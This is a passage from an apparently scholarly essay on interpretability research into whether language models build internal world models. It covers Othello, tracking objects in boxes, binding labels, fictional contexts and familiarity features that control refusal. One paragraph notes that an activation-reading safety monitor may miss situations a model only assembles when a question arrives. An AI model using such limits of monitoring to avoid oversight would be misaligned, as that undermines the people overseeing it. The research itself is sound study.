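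The network can predict trajectories accurately and still yield a wrong force law because it doesn't need forces to continue a curve. It can learn the shapes of orbits and how quickly planets move along them, as Kepler did. It may also use different methods for different kinds of orbit, which would explain why the implied law changed from sample to sample.

The comparison with Newton is a little unfair, however. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion:

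$$m_1 a = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = G\,\frac{m_2}{r^2}$$

A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. The positions therefore contain little information about a planet's mass, $m_1$, but the force is proportional to it. This could account for some of the errors between planets, but not for the poor force predictions along a single planet's orbit, where the mass is constant.

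Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello. A transformer trained on the game did no better than an untrained one. It scored 0.70 for respecting the board, against 0.71 for the untrained one, and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, against 0.84. The trained networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained one to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

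This result is compatible with probes that can read 99.6% of squares, because the linear probes measure what is in the activations of a fixed network, while Vafa and colleagues measure what the network draws on when it learns another task. A board may be present in the activations, and even guide the next move, without the network relying on it to learn something new. Yetman wants a representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, and by that standard the result weakens the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board. It weakens Harding's version of the claim less, because that version concerns one task at a time.

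### Map users and mapmakers

The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that language models build world models. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) accepts that the network uses a real representation of the board, and asks what other abilities follow from having it.

Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes on it. Both can work out routes that nobody has asked about before. They then receive reports on a new area, saying which of the 15 pairs of places have a direct connection. One system draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps the old one. No question about the original area could have revealed this difference, so being able to use a map, even perfectly, doesn't imply being able to make one.

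Wu argues that the edits to Othello-GPT support the claim that the network has acquired a record of the board and uses it to predict moves. They don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Training produced that record from lists of moves, but the training process is no longer available to the network when it plays.

Wu also allows extending a claim to untested cases if we understand the mechanism well enough. If a system has an accurate map and a correct search procedure, we can trust its answers about routes it has never tried. The chess and taxi results show why that condition matters. Researchers could read the taxi's location from the network, but the network's way of getting from one location to the next was unreliable, so its success on ordinary routes did not guarantee success on detours.

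The Othello edits matter for general language models mainly because they show that next-token training can produce an internal record of something that never appears in the training data, and that the network can use that record to choose its output. This refutes any version of the habit account that says such training can't produce stand-ins. The edits don't show how often models like Claude or ChatGPT form stand-ins, or how good they are.

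There are reasons to expect language models to differ from these networks in both directions. Nanda, writing about the Othello work, warns that the game is far simpler than language, and that Othello-GPT probably has more parameters than it needs, while language models always have fewer than they could use. A network with spare capacity can store hundreds of separate rules for separate squares. A general model has more reason to save capacity. It also answers many kinds of question about the same things, whereas the chess and taxi networks only had to predict the next step, so a single reusable record would be more useful to it.

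The training data may matter more than model size. Othello-GPT represented the board most accurately when it was trained on millions of random games, which cover the rules far more evenly than human games do. Ordinary text is more like the championship games and the taxi rides, because people write about what interests them and seldom describe the unusual cases that would distinguish a rule from a common pattern. If general models have the same weakness, it should appear when a familiar situation changes in an unusual way, such as when Ruth's story goes on to swap the contents of the teapot and the tin several times.

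## Does a model keep track of objects that a text has described?

One sentence in Ruth's story is enough to locate her ring. If she had moved it twice before leaving for the coast, a correct answer would depend on several sentences taken in the right order. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reduced stories of this kind to a test with boxes. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, which put objects into boxes, remove them or move them from one box to another. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". Here is a shortened example with three boxes:

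> The ring is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and the clock and the spoon are in Box 2. Put the key into Box 1. Remove the spoon from Box 2. Move the ring from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The right answer is the peach, the key and the ring, in any order. Kim and Schuster chose the objects and operations at random so that a model couldn't rely on where things usually go, such as eggs into a bowl in a recipe. They also left out any operation that simply empties a box, because after such an operation a model could ignore everything the text had said about that box.

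A model could find the answer by keeping a *running record* of the scene and updating it after every sentence:

| After this sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | ring | peach | clock, spoon |
| Put the key into Box 1 | ring | peach, key | clock, spoon |
| Remove the spoon from Box 2 | ring | peach, key | clock |
| Move the ring from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, key, ring | clock |

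The network's activations would then contain the bottom row as soon as the last operation ended, before the question named a box. The network would use the same record to answer questions about any of the boxes.

Alternatively, the model could search the text only when asked about a box. At "Box 1 contains the", attention would pick out the clauses that mention Box 1 and collect the peach, the key and the ring, leaving out anything that another clause had removed. Until then, the activations would hold only the information from each clause separately, and would not mark Box 0 as empty.

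The design of most current language models makes a running record hard to keep. Once such a model has processed a word, its activations at that word never change, so the sentence that moves the ring can't correct what the network computed earlier at "Box 0". The model has to store any updated record at a later position, and each update that builds on the previous one needs at least one more layer. The same limit applies to Othello-GPT's record of the board.

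### Beakers, boxes and stories

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, reported early evidence of something like a running record of the objects in a text. They further trained the language models BART and T5 on texts in which someone drains, pours and mixes coloured liquids in seven beakers. They then trained linear probes to read each beaker's current contents from the activations at the words that first described it. With T5, the probe identified the full contents correctly for 75.5% of the beakers.

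Li, Nye and Andreas also edited these activations. They took one text in which the first beaker was drained and another in which the second was drained, and copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first. This should produce a scene with both beakers empty, which neither text described. After the edit, T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 29.1% and 37.9% for the unedited activations from the two texts.

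Kim and Schuster reanalysed the probe's successes and found that most were easy cases. An instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers still had their initial contents at the time of probing. Many others were empty, which can be established from "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held. These two kinds of case made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right about 86.8% of them and only 3.1% of the rest. The editing experiment has a similar weakness, since it also concerned drained beakers. It is good evidence that the models used the edited states, but those states may have recorded little more than which beaker had been drained.

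BART and T5 also have an advantage over ChatGPT and similar models, because the part of the network that processes the input uses later words as well as earlier ones to represent each word. The activations at a beaker's first description can therefore reflect what happens to it afterwards, so the result doesn't carry over directly to models that process text strictly from left to right.

On the boxes task, the original GPT-3 failed when operations had changed a box's contents, and GPT-3.5 often succeeded. Kim and Schuster pointed out that GPT-3.5 had trained on large amounts of computer code. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) found that extra training on code helped other models.

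In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that the boxes task is closer to running a program than to reading. They wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked where one of the objects ended up. Models with as few as 410 million parameters did about as well as people at choosing between a right and a wrong ending. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters stayed close to perfect however many objects the story involved, while people's accuracy on open questions fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the hardest they read. The models did about as well when the objects had invented names or were in very unlikely places, so familiar associations between objects and places can't explain the scores.

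The comparison with people is uneven, because the participants had 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 seconds to answer, presumably from memory, while the models still had every word in their input. The results also can't show whether a model keeps a running record of the objects or searches the text when asked, since it could answer many of the questions by finding the last place the story links to the object.

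### Labels that pair objects with boxes

Before any operation, the model already has to keep the ring paired with Box 0 and the peach with Box 1. This is the problem of *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark such pairs with what they call binding IDs, which are vectors added to the activations for each member of a pair. Simplified, the activations for the first clause of the example would be

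$$h_{\text{ring}} \approx v_{\text{ring}} + o_0, \qquad h_{\text{Box 0}} \approx v_{\text{Box 0}} + b_0$$

where $v$ carries the meaning of the word, and $o_0$ and $b_0$ are matching labels for an object and its box. The peach and Box 1 get the labels $o_1$ and $b_1$. To answer a question about Box 1, the network has to find the object whose label matches that of Box 1. Vectors chosen at random don't work as labels, but points between or beyond two working labels often do. Labels that are close together are hard for the model to tell apart.

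The labels don't depend on which object is in which box, so they aren't learned links between particular words. The model can use them to pair a ring with a box even if the two have never appeared together in the training data.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a network uses labels of this kind to reach an answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer takes shape in these stages:

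1. In layers 20 to 34, the words for the characters and containers carry *ordering IDs*, labels that mark each as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the word "coffee" has copies of both labels, along with its own label as the second drink. The copies serve as an *address* and the drink's label is the *payload*.
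3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels also reach the last token. There they act as *pointers*. Attention matches them to the address at "coffee" and brings back the payload, "second drink".
4. From about layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds this label, but not yet the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the label to find the second drink and fetches the word itself.

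Prakash and colleagues call each cycle of matching and fetching a *lookback*. Their most convincing test used a second story in which Carla and the cup came first and the drinks were new, so that the right answer was "tea". They copied the activation at the last token of this story into the model's run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the activation contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied activation must have carried something like "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

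The same method works when the text states that one character can see what another does. The network gives that sentence its own label and uses that label to look up what the observed character did.

Lookbacks fall between a running record and a search. The network labels the drinks as it reads the story, but it finds the relevant drink only when the question arrives. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because the model has no information about later questions when it processes a story, and labelled items can help to answer many of them.

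### Three ways to find the right pair

A label that records only an item's place in a list becomes unreliable when the list is long. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine three methods, which they separated by copying the last token's activation from one text into another. Their design, translated into boxes, works like this:

- **Original text:** Box 0 holds the ring, Box 1 the peach, Box 2 the clock and Box 3 the spoon. The question is about Box 3.
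- **Second text:** Box 1 holds the ring, Box 0 the clock, Box 2 the peach and Box 3 the spoon. The question is about Box 0, which comes second in the list.

After the activation from the second text replaces the original one, each method predicts a different answer. The *positional* method selects whatever is second in the list, which is "peach". The *lexical* method retrieves the contents of Box 0, which is "ring". The *reflexive* method follows a pointer to one particular word, the second text's answer, which is "clock".

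The reflexive method is needed for the reverse question, which box holds the ring. In "Box 0 holds the ring", the network processes "Box 0" before it reaches "ring", so the activations at "Box 0" can't contain any information about the ring that a search could match. An earlier step has to find the right clause and produce a pointer to the box. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed that this pointer is different from the answer. When the word it pointed to was missing from the original text, copying the pointer did not produce that word, but copying the activation one layer later did.

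In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the positional signal spread over neighbouring groups, and the other methods narrowed it down. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the score for the item in group $i$ as a sum:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

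Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three methods pick out. The first term is a bell curve that is wider for groups in the middle of the list, and each of the other terms adds weight to a single group. The probabilities from this formula matched those of Gemma-2-2B with an average score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely.

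*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) describes labels that track both the person and the kind of fact. The texts give several facts about each person, such as that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. If Jose is the second person described and current home is the second kind of fact, "Berlin" belongs in the second row and second column of a grid. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activations at such words form a rough grid in a space of a few dimensions. The researchers moved the activation at "Berlin" around this grid, and the model was most likely to give "Berlin" as Jose's home when the activation was in the correct cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

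The grid kept its shape when the researchers changed the order of the facts about the second and third people, and facts of similar meaning had similar positions, so it isn't just a count of how many words have gone by. But the texts covered only a few people, so they don't test the long lists in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues found position unreliable. The texts also didn't describe anything changing, and a grid that places the ring in Box 0 would be out of date after the ring moves to Box 1.

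### Looking for a running record

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for an up-to-date record in Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Most of their experiments used CodeLlama-13B. They trained two kinds of linear probe on the activation at the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". For each of 100 objects, a *global* probe predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, if any. A *local* probe predicted only whether the object was in the box being asked about.

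Any one text mentions only a few of the 100 objects, so a probe could score well by always choosing "none". Tang and colleagues therefore reported accuracy for mentioned objects alone. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Other probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned. So the activation contained some information about all the objects, but a linear probe could read their locations well only for the box in question. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

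We would most expect a network to have narrowed its attention to one box at the last token, so a complete record could be somewhere else. Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop after the final operation and got worse results. In another test, they probed the box number in each operation for that box's contents so far, but most of the objects that these probes placed in a box were not there. This test covered only the last layer, though, and a network may have stopped using a record by then, as Llama-2 seems to have done with release dates.

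Tang and colleagues found that the earlier contents of Box 1, such as the peach alone, were not readable in earlier layers than its final contents, even when they counted only texts that the model had answered correctly. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects from the whole text in parallel once it reaches the question, rather than working through the operations on the box one at a time as the last token passes through the layers. In earlier work, small transformers trained on reordering tasks did combine steps from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that models have less need to do this in the boxes task, because each operation names the objects it affects.

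The probing experiments used prompts without worked examples, and the models did not do very well on the task in these conditions. Without examples, Llama-3.1-70B listed exactly the right contents for only 28.8% of boxes affected by one operation, compared with 91.3% when given two examples. Tang and colleagues also found signs that adding examples changes how some models process removals. Their results are strong evidence that models can answer without a running record, but weaker evidence that a model never keeps one when it does the task well.

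### A tag that removes an object from every box

The model processes a statement that the key is put into Box 1 much as it processes the initial description of the boxes. Tang and colleagues found that the two cases use partly different attention heads, but that both pass an object's position to the last token along the same directions in the activations. The model then uses the position to find the object's name, as in a lookback.

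Removal is harder to study because its effect is to keep a word from appearing. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the spoon from Box 2". The sentence made the spoon less likely relative to the other objects. The effect was weaker but still present when the question was about a different box.

Tang and colleagues suspected that the network attaches a "removed" tag to something in the sentence, and trained probes to look for one. Probes at both the object's name and the box number could detect whether an operation had removed the object from the box, and those at the box number were more accurate. The researchers then erased this information from one place at a time. Erasing it at "spoon" could make the spoon reappear in the answer, while erasing it at "Box 2" had no effect on the spoon. The network therefore did not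 use the information at the box number, at least for this task, and the tag it did use marked the spoon as removed without specifying a box.

This shortcut works in the original boxes task because no two boxes contain the same kind of object, so an object removed from one box is never still in another. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three situations the task leaves out, and wrote 300 texts for each. They also tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag in a single layer. The table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object, and the share of those failures repaired by erasing the tag in the best layer.

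| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

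The pills are the fairest test because the correct answer is clear. By contrast, when the text removes a hat from a box that never held it, even a careful reader might wonder whether the hat is still in Box 3. Erasing the tag fixed nearly three-quarters of the pill failures in both models. The repair rates are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results.

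The larger model almost never failed when the peach returned. A tag that suppressed the peach regardless of what came later would have caused many more failures, so Llama-3.1-70B must have some way of taking the order of the two sentences into account. (Its 50% repair rate in that row comes from only a handful of failures.)

### Swapping two boxes

A tag can't handle a swap, because both objects are still present afterwards. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S then change places, and the model is asked what Box R contains. Oh and Demberg propose that the original labels stay as they were and that the network redirects the search when the question arrives. If the model kept a running record, it would instead rewrite the contents of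 both boxes at the swap. In the proposed mechanism, a search for the label of either swapped box becomes a search for the label of the other, and searches for all other labels stay the same. A question about Box R, which has label 0, therefore becomes a search for the object with label 1, the sock.

Oh and Demberg tested this in two Gemma and two Llama models. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sock's first mention in the text, without passing through an updated record of Box R. They also copied activations from a text with a different arrangement. Copying them at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about the box named in the original question. Copying them at the colon where the answer begins had a stronger and more consistent effect for all three boxes. If the full stop held a complete record, copying there should have changed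 the answers for every box, so this result is more direct evidence against such a record than a failed probe is.

Oh and Demberg traced the redirection to a small group of attention heads. With only 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads active, the model still chose the right object 89% of the time. With random sets of 38 heads, it did so 34% of the time, which is about chance for three objects. Some of the heads in the group determine which object the model retrieves. When they gave these heads the attention pattern from a text that called for the object with label 0, the score for "rabbit" rose sharply. In Gemma, the labels appear in both the queries and the keys that attention compares, but in Llama they are mainly in the keys.

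Oh and Demberg agree with Tang and colleagues that models resolve changes mostly when the question arrives. But they also found some information about the swap before the question, so the network partly resolves the change as it reads. Their mechanism is also more precise than the removal tag, because it redirects only particular boxes. The grid that Dai and colleagues found is compatible with both papers, since its labels are spread over many words and no single place has to hold the whole scene. It would conflict with them only if the labels at those words changed when the scene did, and a model that reads from left to right can't change the labels at words it has already read.

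### Does a stand-in made on demand represent the scene?

The models in these experiments seem to keep a record of each object but no running list of what each box contains. They attach labels to the peach and the key as they process the text, and work out the contents of Box 1 only when a question requires it.

Prakash and colleagues' evidence indicates that the labels meet Harding's criteria for a representation. They carry information about which things belong together, the network uses them to answer, and copying a label from another story can make the network wrongly answer "beer". They also meet Haugeland's requirement that a stand-in belong to a general scheme, because the same kind of label works for drinks, boxes and cities. A habit theorist would have trouble explaining the answer "beer" as a learned link from the words in either story, because the copied activation came from a story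 that did not involve beer.

The removal tag is much closer to what a habit theorist would predict. A sentence containing "remove" and "spoon" makes the network less likely to output "spoon", whichever box the question is about. The tag represents that the text describes the removal of a spoon, which is less specific than the fact that Box 2 has no spoon in it. Both mechanisms operate in one model on one short text, as Beckmann and Queloz would expect.

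It is less clear that the models represent the scene as a whole. The labels and tags together determine what is in every box, but so does the text itself, and having the text isn't enough for a model to count as representing the scene. On Harding's view, which concerns one task at a time, the state at the last token is a good candidate for a representation of what Box 1 contains. However, the probes establish only that the state carries this information, and nobody has yet edited the assembled contents as a whole to confirm that the model uses them. Yetman's requirement of robust behaviour is harder to meet, because the failure with the two pills is a failure to track a simple change.

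Requiring a running record may also be too strict a standard, even for people. Drożdż and Heilbron cite research suggesting that human readers often settle for a "good-enough" understanding and don't build a detailed model of the situation. A reader who has to think back to work out where the ring is now can still have a representation of Ruth putting it in the teapot.

A model that reasons in writing can instead keep a running record in its own text, like the bartender's row of glasses. After the second sentence, it can write "Box 1 now contains the peach and the key" and start from there when it reaches the next operation. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning also helps because the network has to preserve its tags over shorter stretches of text.

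These findings affect what a safety monitor could read from a model's activations. Dai and colleagues applied their grid to texts about a nurse and a chief executive, and used the activation at "female" to tell which of them the text described as a woman. They were right 95% of the time when the text matched the stereotype and 94% when it contradicted it. A monitor can therefore detect some pairings as the model reads them. But if the model works out the current situation only when a question requires it, a monitor that looks for the whole situation beforehand may not find it.

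## What happens inside a model when the thing it talks about is fictional or does not exist?

Ruth's ring never existed, so if a network has a record of where the ring is, everything in that record came from text. This makes fictional and invented things a useful test. When a model writes about Moscow, a causal chain connects the city to the model through people who visited it and what they wrote. No such chain starts from Sherlock Holmes, or from a basketball player whose name a researcher has just made up, yet a model can write about either as fluently as about Moscow.

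These cases also separate whether something exists from how much people have written about it, though the two usually go together. People have written a great deal about Holmes even though he doesn't exist, while a small, real village may appear in almost no text.

### A cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting

Some texts explicitly mark a thing as not real by placing it in a painting, a dream or someone's belief. Steele and colleagues used such texts in their work on the cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, usually with 240 texts per condition. Each text gave an object two of four possible colours, in random order, and then mentioned the object again.

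At that last mention, linear probes on Qwen read the real colour correctly 96% of the time and the painted colour 94% of the time, where chance is 25%, so the model keeps both colours. It also keeps track of which context a property belongs to. A direction that separated "in reality" from "in the movie" for some properties, such as hair or wealth, also separated them for others, such as size.

The patching tests suggest that the model uses this information, although even an arbitrary edit often transfers it. In Qwen, copying a single random dimension from another text produced the painted colour 58% of the time. One learned dimension raised this to 88%, and four raised it to 100%. A direction calculated by subtracting averages did no better than the random one.

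To measure how well control carries over from one kind of context to others, they used eight-dimensional subspaces. If $c$ is the share of answers that a subspace changes in the other contexts, $w$ the share in its own context and $r$ the share that a random subspace changes, the *transfer index* is

$$T = \frac{c - r}{w - r}$$

An index of 0 means that the subspace works no better elsewhere than a random one, and 1 means that it works as well there as where it was trained. Random subspaces changed roughly 30% of answers.

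| Model | Answers changed in other contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a single shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, although some runs of Qwen and Falcon3 fall below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

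A learned link between the word "painting" and the colour that follows it can't explain why a subspace trained on hypotheticals controls answers about beliefs. But the subspace might only separate what the text calls real from everything else, without distinguishing a painting from a dream. Steele and colleagues leave this open for simple contexts. In further experiments, mostly on larger models, they found separate controls for what Alice believes and what she used to believe. But the models had trouble with beliefs that were only possible. When a text stated that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, they often answered "red" for both the actual and the possible belief.

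The main experiments used small models and template sentences. The control for paintings still worked when the wording changed to "shows" or "depicts", but nobody has tried it on natural prose. "Reality" also has a limited meaning here, because the blue cup is as invented as the green one. The subspace separates what a text presents as actual from what it presents as something else, and a model could make that distinction without any connection to real cups.

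### When nearby words decide the answer

Earlier evidence gave less support to the idea that models keep imaginary situations separate from real ones. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave five models texts that begin by supposing that cats were vegetarians, then compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as what families would feed them. A model could get this right just because the word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely, so they added a version in which the next sentence begins "In reality". This makes "fish" the right answer even though the word "vegetarians" is still there. The table shows how often each model gave words like "cabbages" the higher probability in the study's larger set of texts.

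| Model | Within the supposition (higher is better) | After "In reality" (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% |

Only GPT-3 changed its preference much, and it did poorly when the text replaced "cats" with "pets", so that knowing what cats eat couldn't help. If a text supposes that the pets *were* vegetarians and continues "In fact", the pets presumably eat fish, but GPT-3 preferred "fish" only 47.6% of the time.

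In the cup experiment, every text mentions both colours, so a single word with strong associations can't favour one of them. This makes the experiment better evidence of a mechanism for separating contexts, but it doesn't show that the mechanism still determines the answer when a word like "vegetarians" favours a different one. The habit account may be correct for many of the older models' answers.

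Text often describes imaginary things without a phrase that marks them as imaginary, but models still seem to carry some information about how far an event departs from the ordinary. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) identifies directions in models' internal representations that separate probable events from improbable ones, improbable from impossible, and impossible from inconceivable. A sentence's position along the first direction correlates with how likely people judge the event to be, and its position along the last correlates with how easy the sentence is to picture.

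Role-play that isn't labelled as fiction can change a model's internal representations more than a story that is. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model scripts of conversations, including one in which an AI describes the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the probe's readings reversed, so that incorrect answers registered as correct. Readings for general science questions stayed about the same. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

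*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports more stability. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning could all make models speak as historical figures while truth-probe readings barely changed, although more thorough character training began to shift those readings. The two results may be compatible, since Lampinen and colleagues also found little change outside the topic of the conversation. Either way, a probe reading of "true" early in a conversation may not mean the same thing later.

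### Famous fictions and made-up names

Models usually classify well-known fictional things correctly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked a model whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of "real" as the next word. That probability averaged 99.4% for real things and 0.2% for famous fictional things of the same type, such as real and fictional rivers. Made-up names may be a little harder. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) assembled a set of real, fictional and made-up things and discarded five that its model classified wrongly or could not place. Four of those five were made up.

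A model can therefore have plenty of information about Holmes, including that he is fictional, but it has much less about an invented name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs of this difference in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, to look for features that were active on only one of the two groups.

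The best features worked for all four types of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest features were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

Ferrando and colleagues also changed these features in the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2, which sometimes decline to answer, and used random features as a comparison. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2B model made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more than strengthening the "known" feature did.

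The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so some of these effects could come from states that no text would produce. Evidence from attention heads makes the interpretation more plausible. Certain heads move facts from a name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less even to a known name. The feature therefore seems to interfere with looking up facts and to make refusal more likely.

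### A refusal that familiarity switches off

Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the Dallas experiment, proposes how such features lead to an answer or a refusal. Haiku completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

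According to the study, the model refuses by default. Features associated with being unable to answer are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names increase their activity. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal and let the model answer "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to prediction, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The edits also had to be large, so the account is probably incomplete.

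A mechanism like this can go wrong when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku refuse to answer. Haiku had some information about Karpathy but not enough to answer the question, and its familiarity with his name let it answer anyway.

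Later work extends these results to other models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Steering one way raised the refusal rate for well-known Polish names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero.

Not every model acts on this kind of information. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Simple measures of the activations before the answer separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom were invented, the models refused only twice and hedged once. The same measures separated famous names from real but obscure ones about as well, so they can't reflect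 existence alone and seem to depend more on the text a model has seen.

### Inventions with and without something behind them

A false answer might draw on a lot of specific information or almost none. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two. If it writes that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it probably has no association between her and Portland.

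Researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts and blocked attention from the name in each one. They called a false answer *associated* if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated false ones and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Some of the unassociated answers must still depend partly on the name, since many correct answers would also fall below an average. But the activations at the last word suggest a real difference. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between activations for different prompts (1 means they point in the same direction) was about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated false ones, but about 0.5 for unassociated answers. We would expect this if the shared wording of the prompts contributed more to the activations for unknown people,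 and the names less.

This is the strongest evidence here against inferring a representation from fluency. "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland" is as fluent as a true sentence about Obama, and its wording doesn't show that the model had little information about her. A probe on the last word's activations separated unassociated answers from correct ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.69 for associated answers. So an internal state that carries specific information about Obama can still produce a false answer that is hard for the probe to distinguish from a correct one.

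### Does the model at least represent athletes?

A defender of the representation account can reply that Haiku answered the question about Batkin with a sport, not a city or a colour. Even if it had no information about Batkin, it may have represented him as a person and the question as one about sport. On this view, fluent invention still rests on representations, but they are representations of general kinds.

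There is good evidence for part of this. In the question about Jordan, Anthropic's researchers found two routes to "Basketball". One used features specific to Jordan, and the other was a general route, triggered by the word "sport", that promoted the names of sports. The general route is still available when the name is unfamiliar. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024). A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored that fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. They found that recall of exact facts depended on MLPs in the middle layers, while guesses and rules of thumb depended more on late MLPs at the last word.

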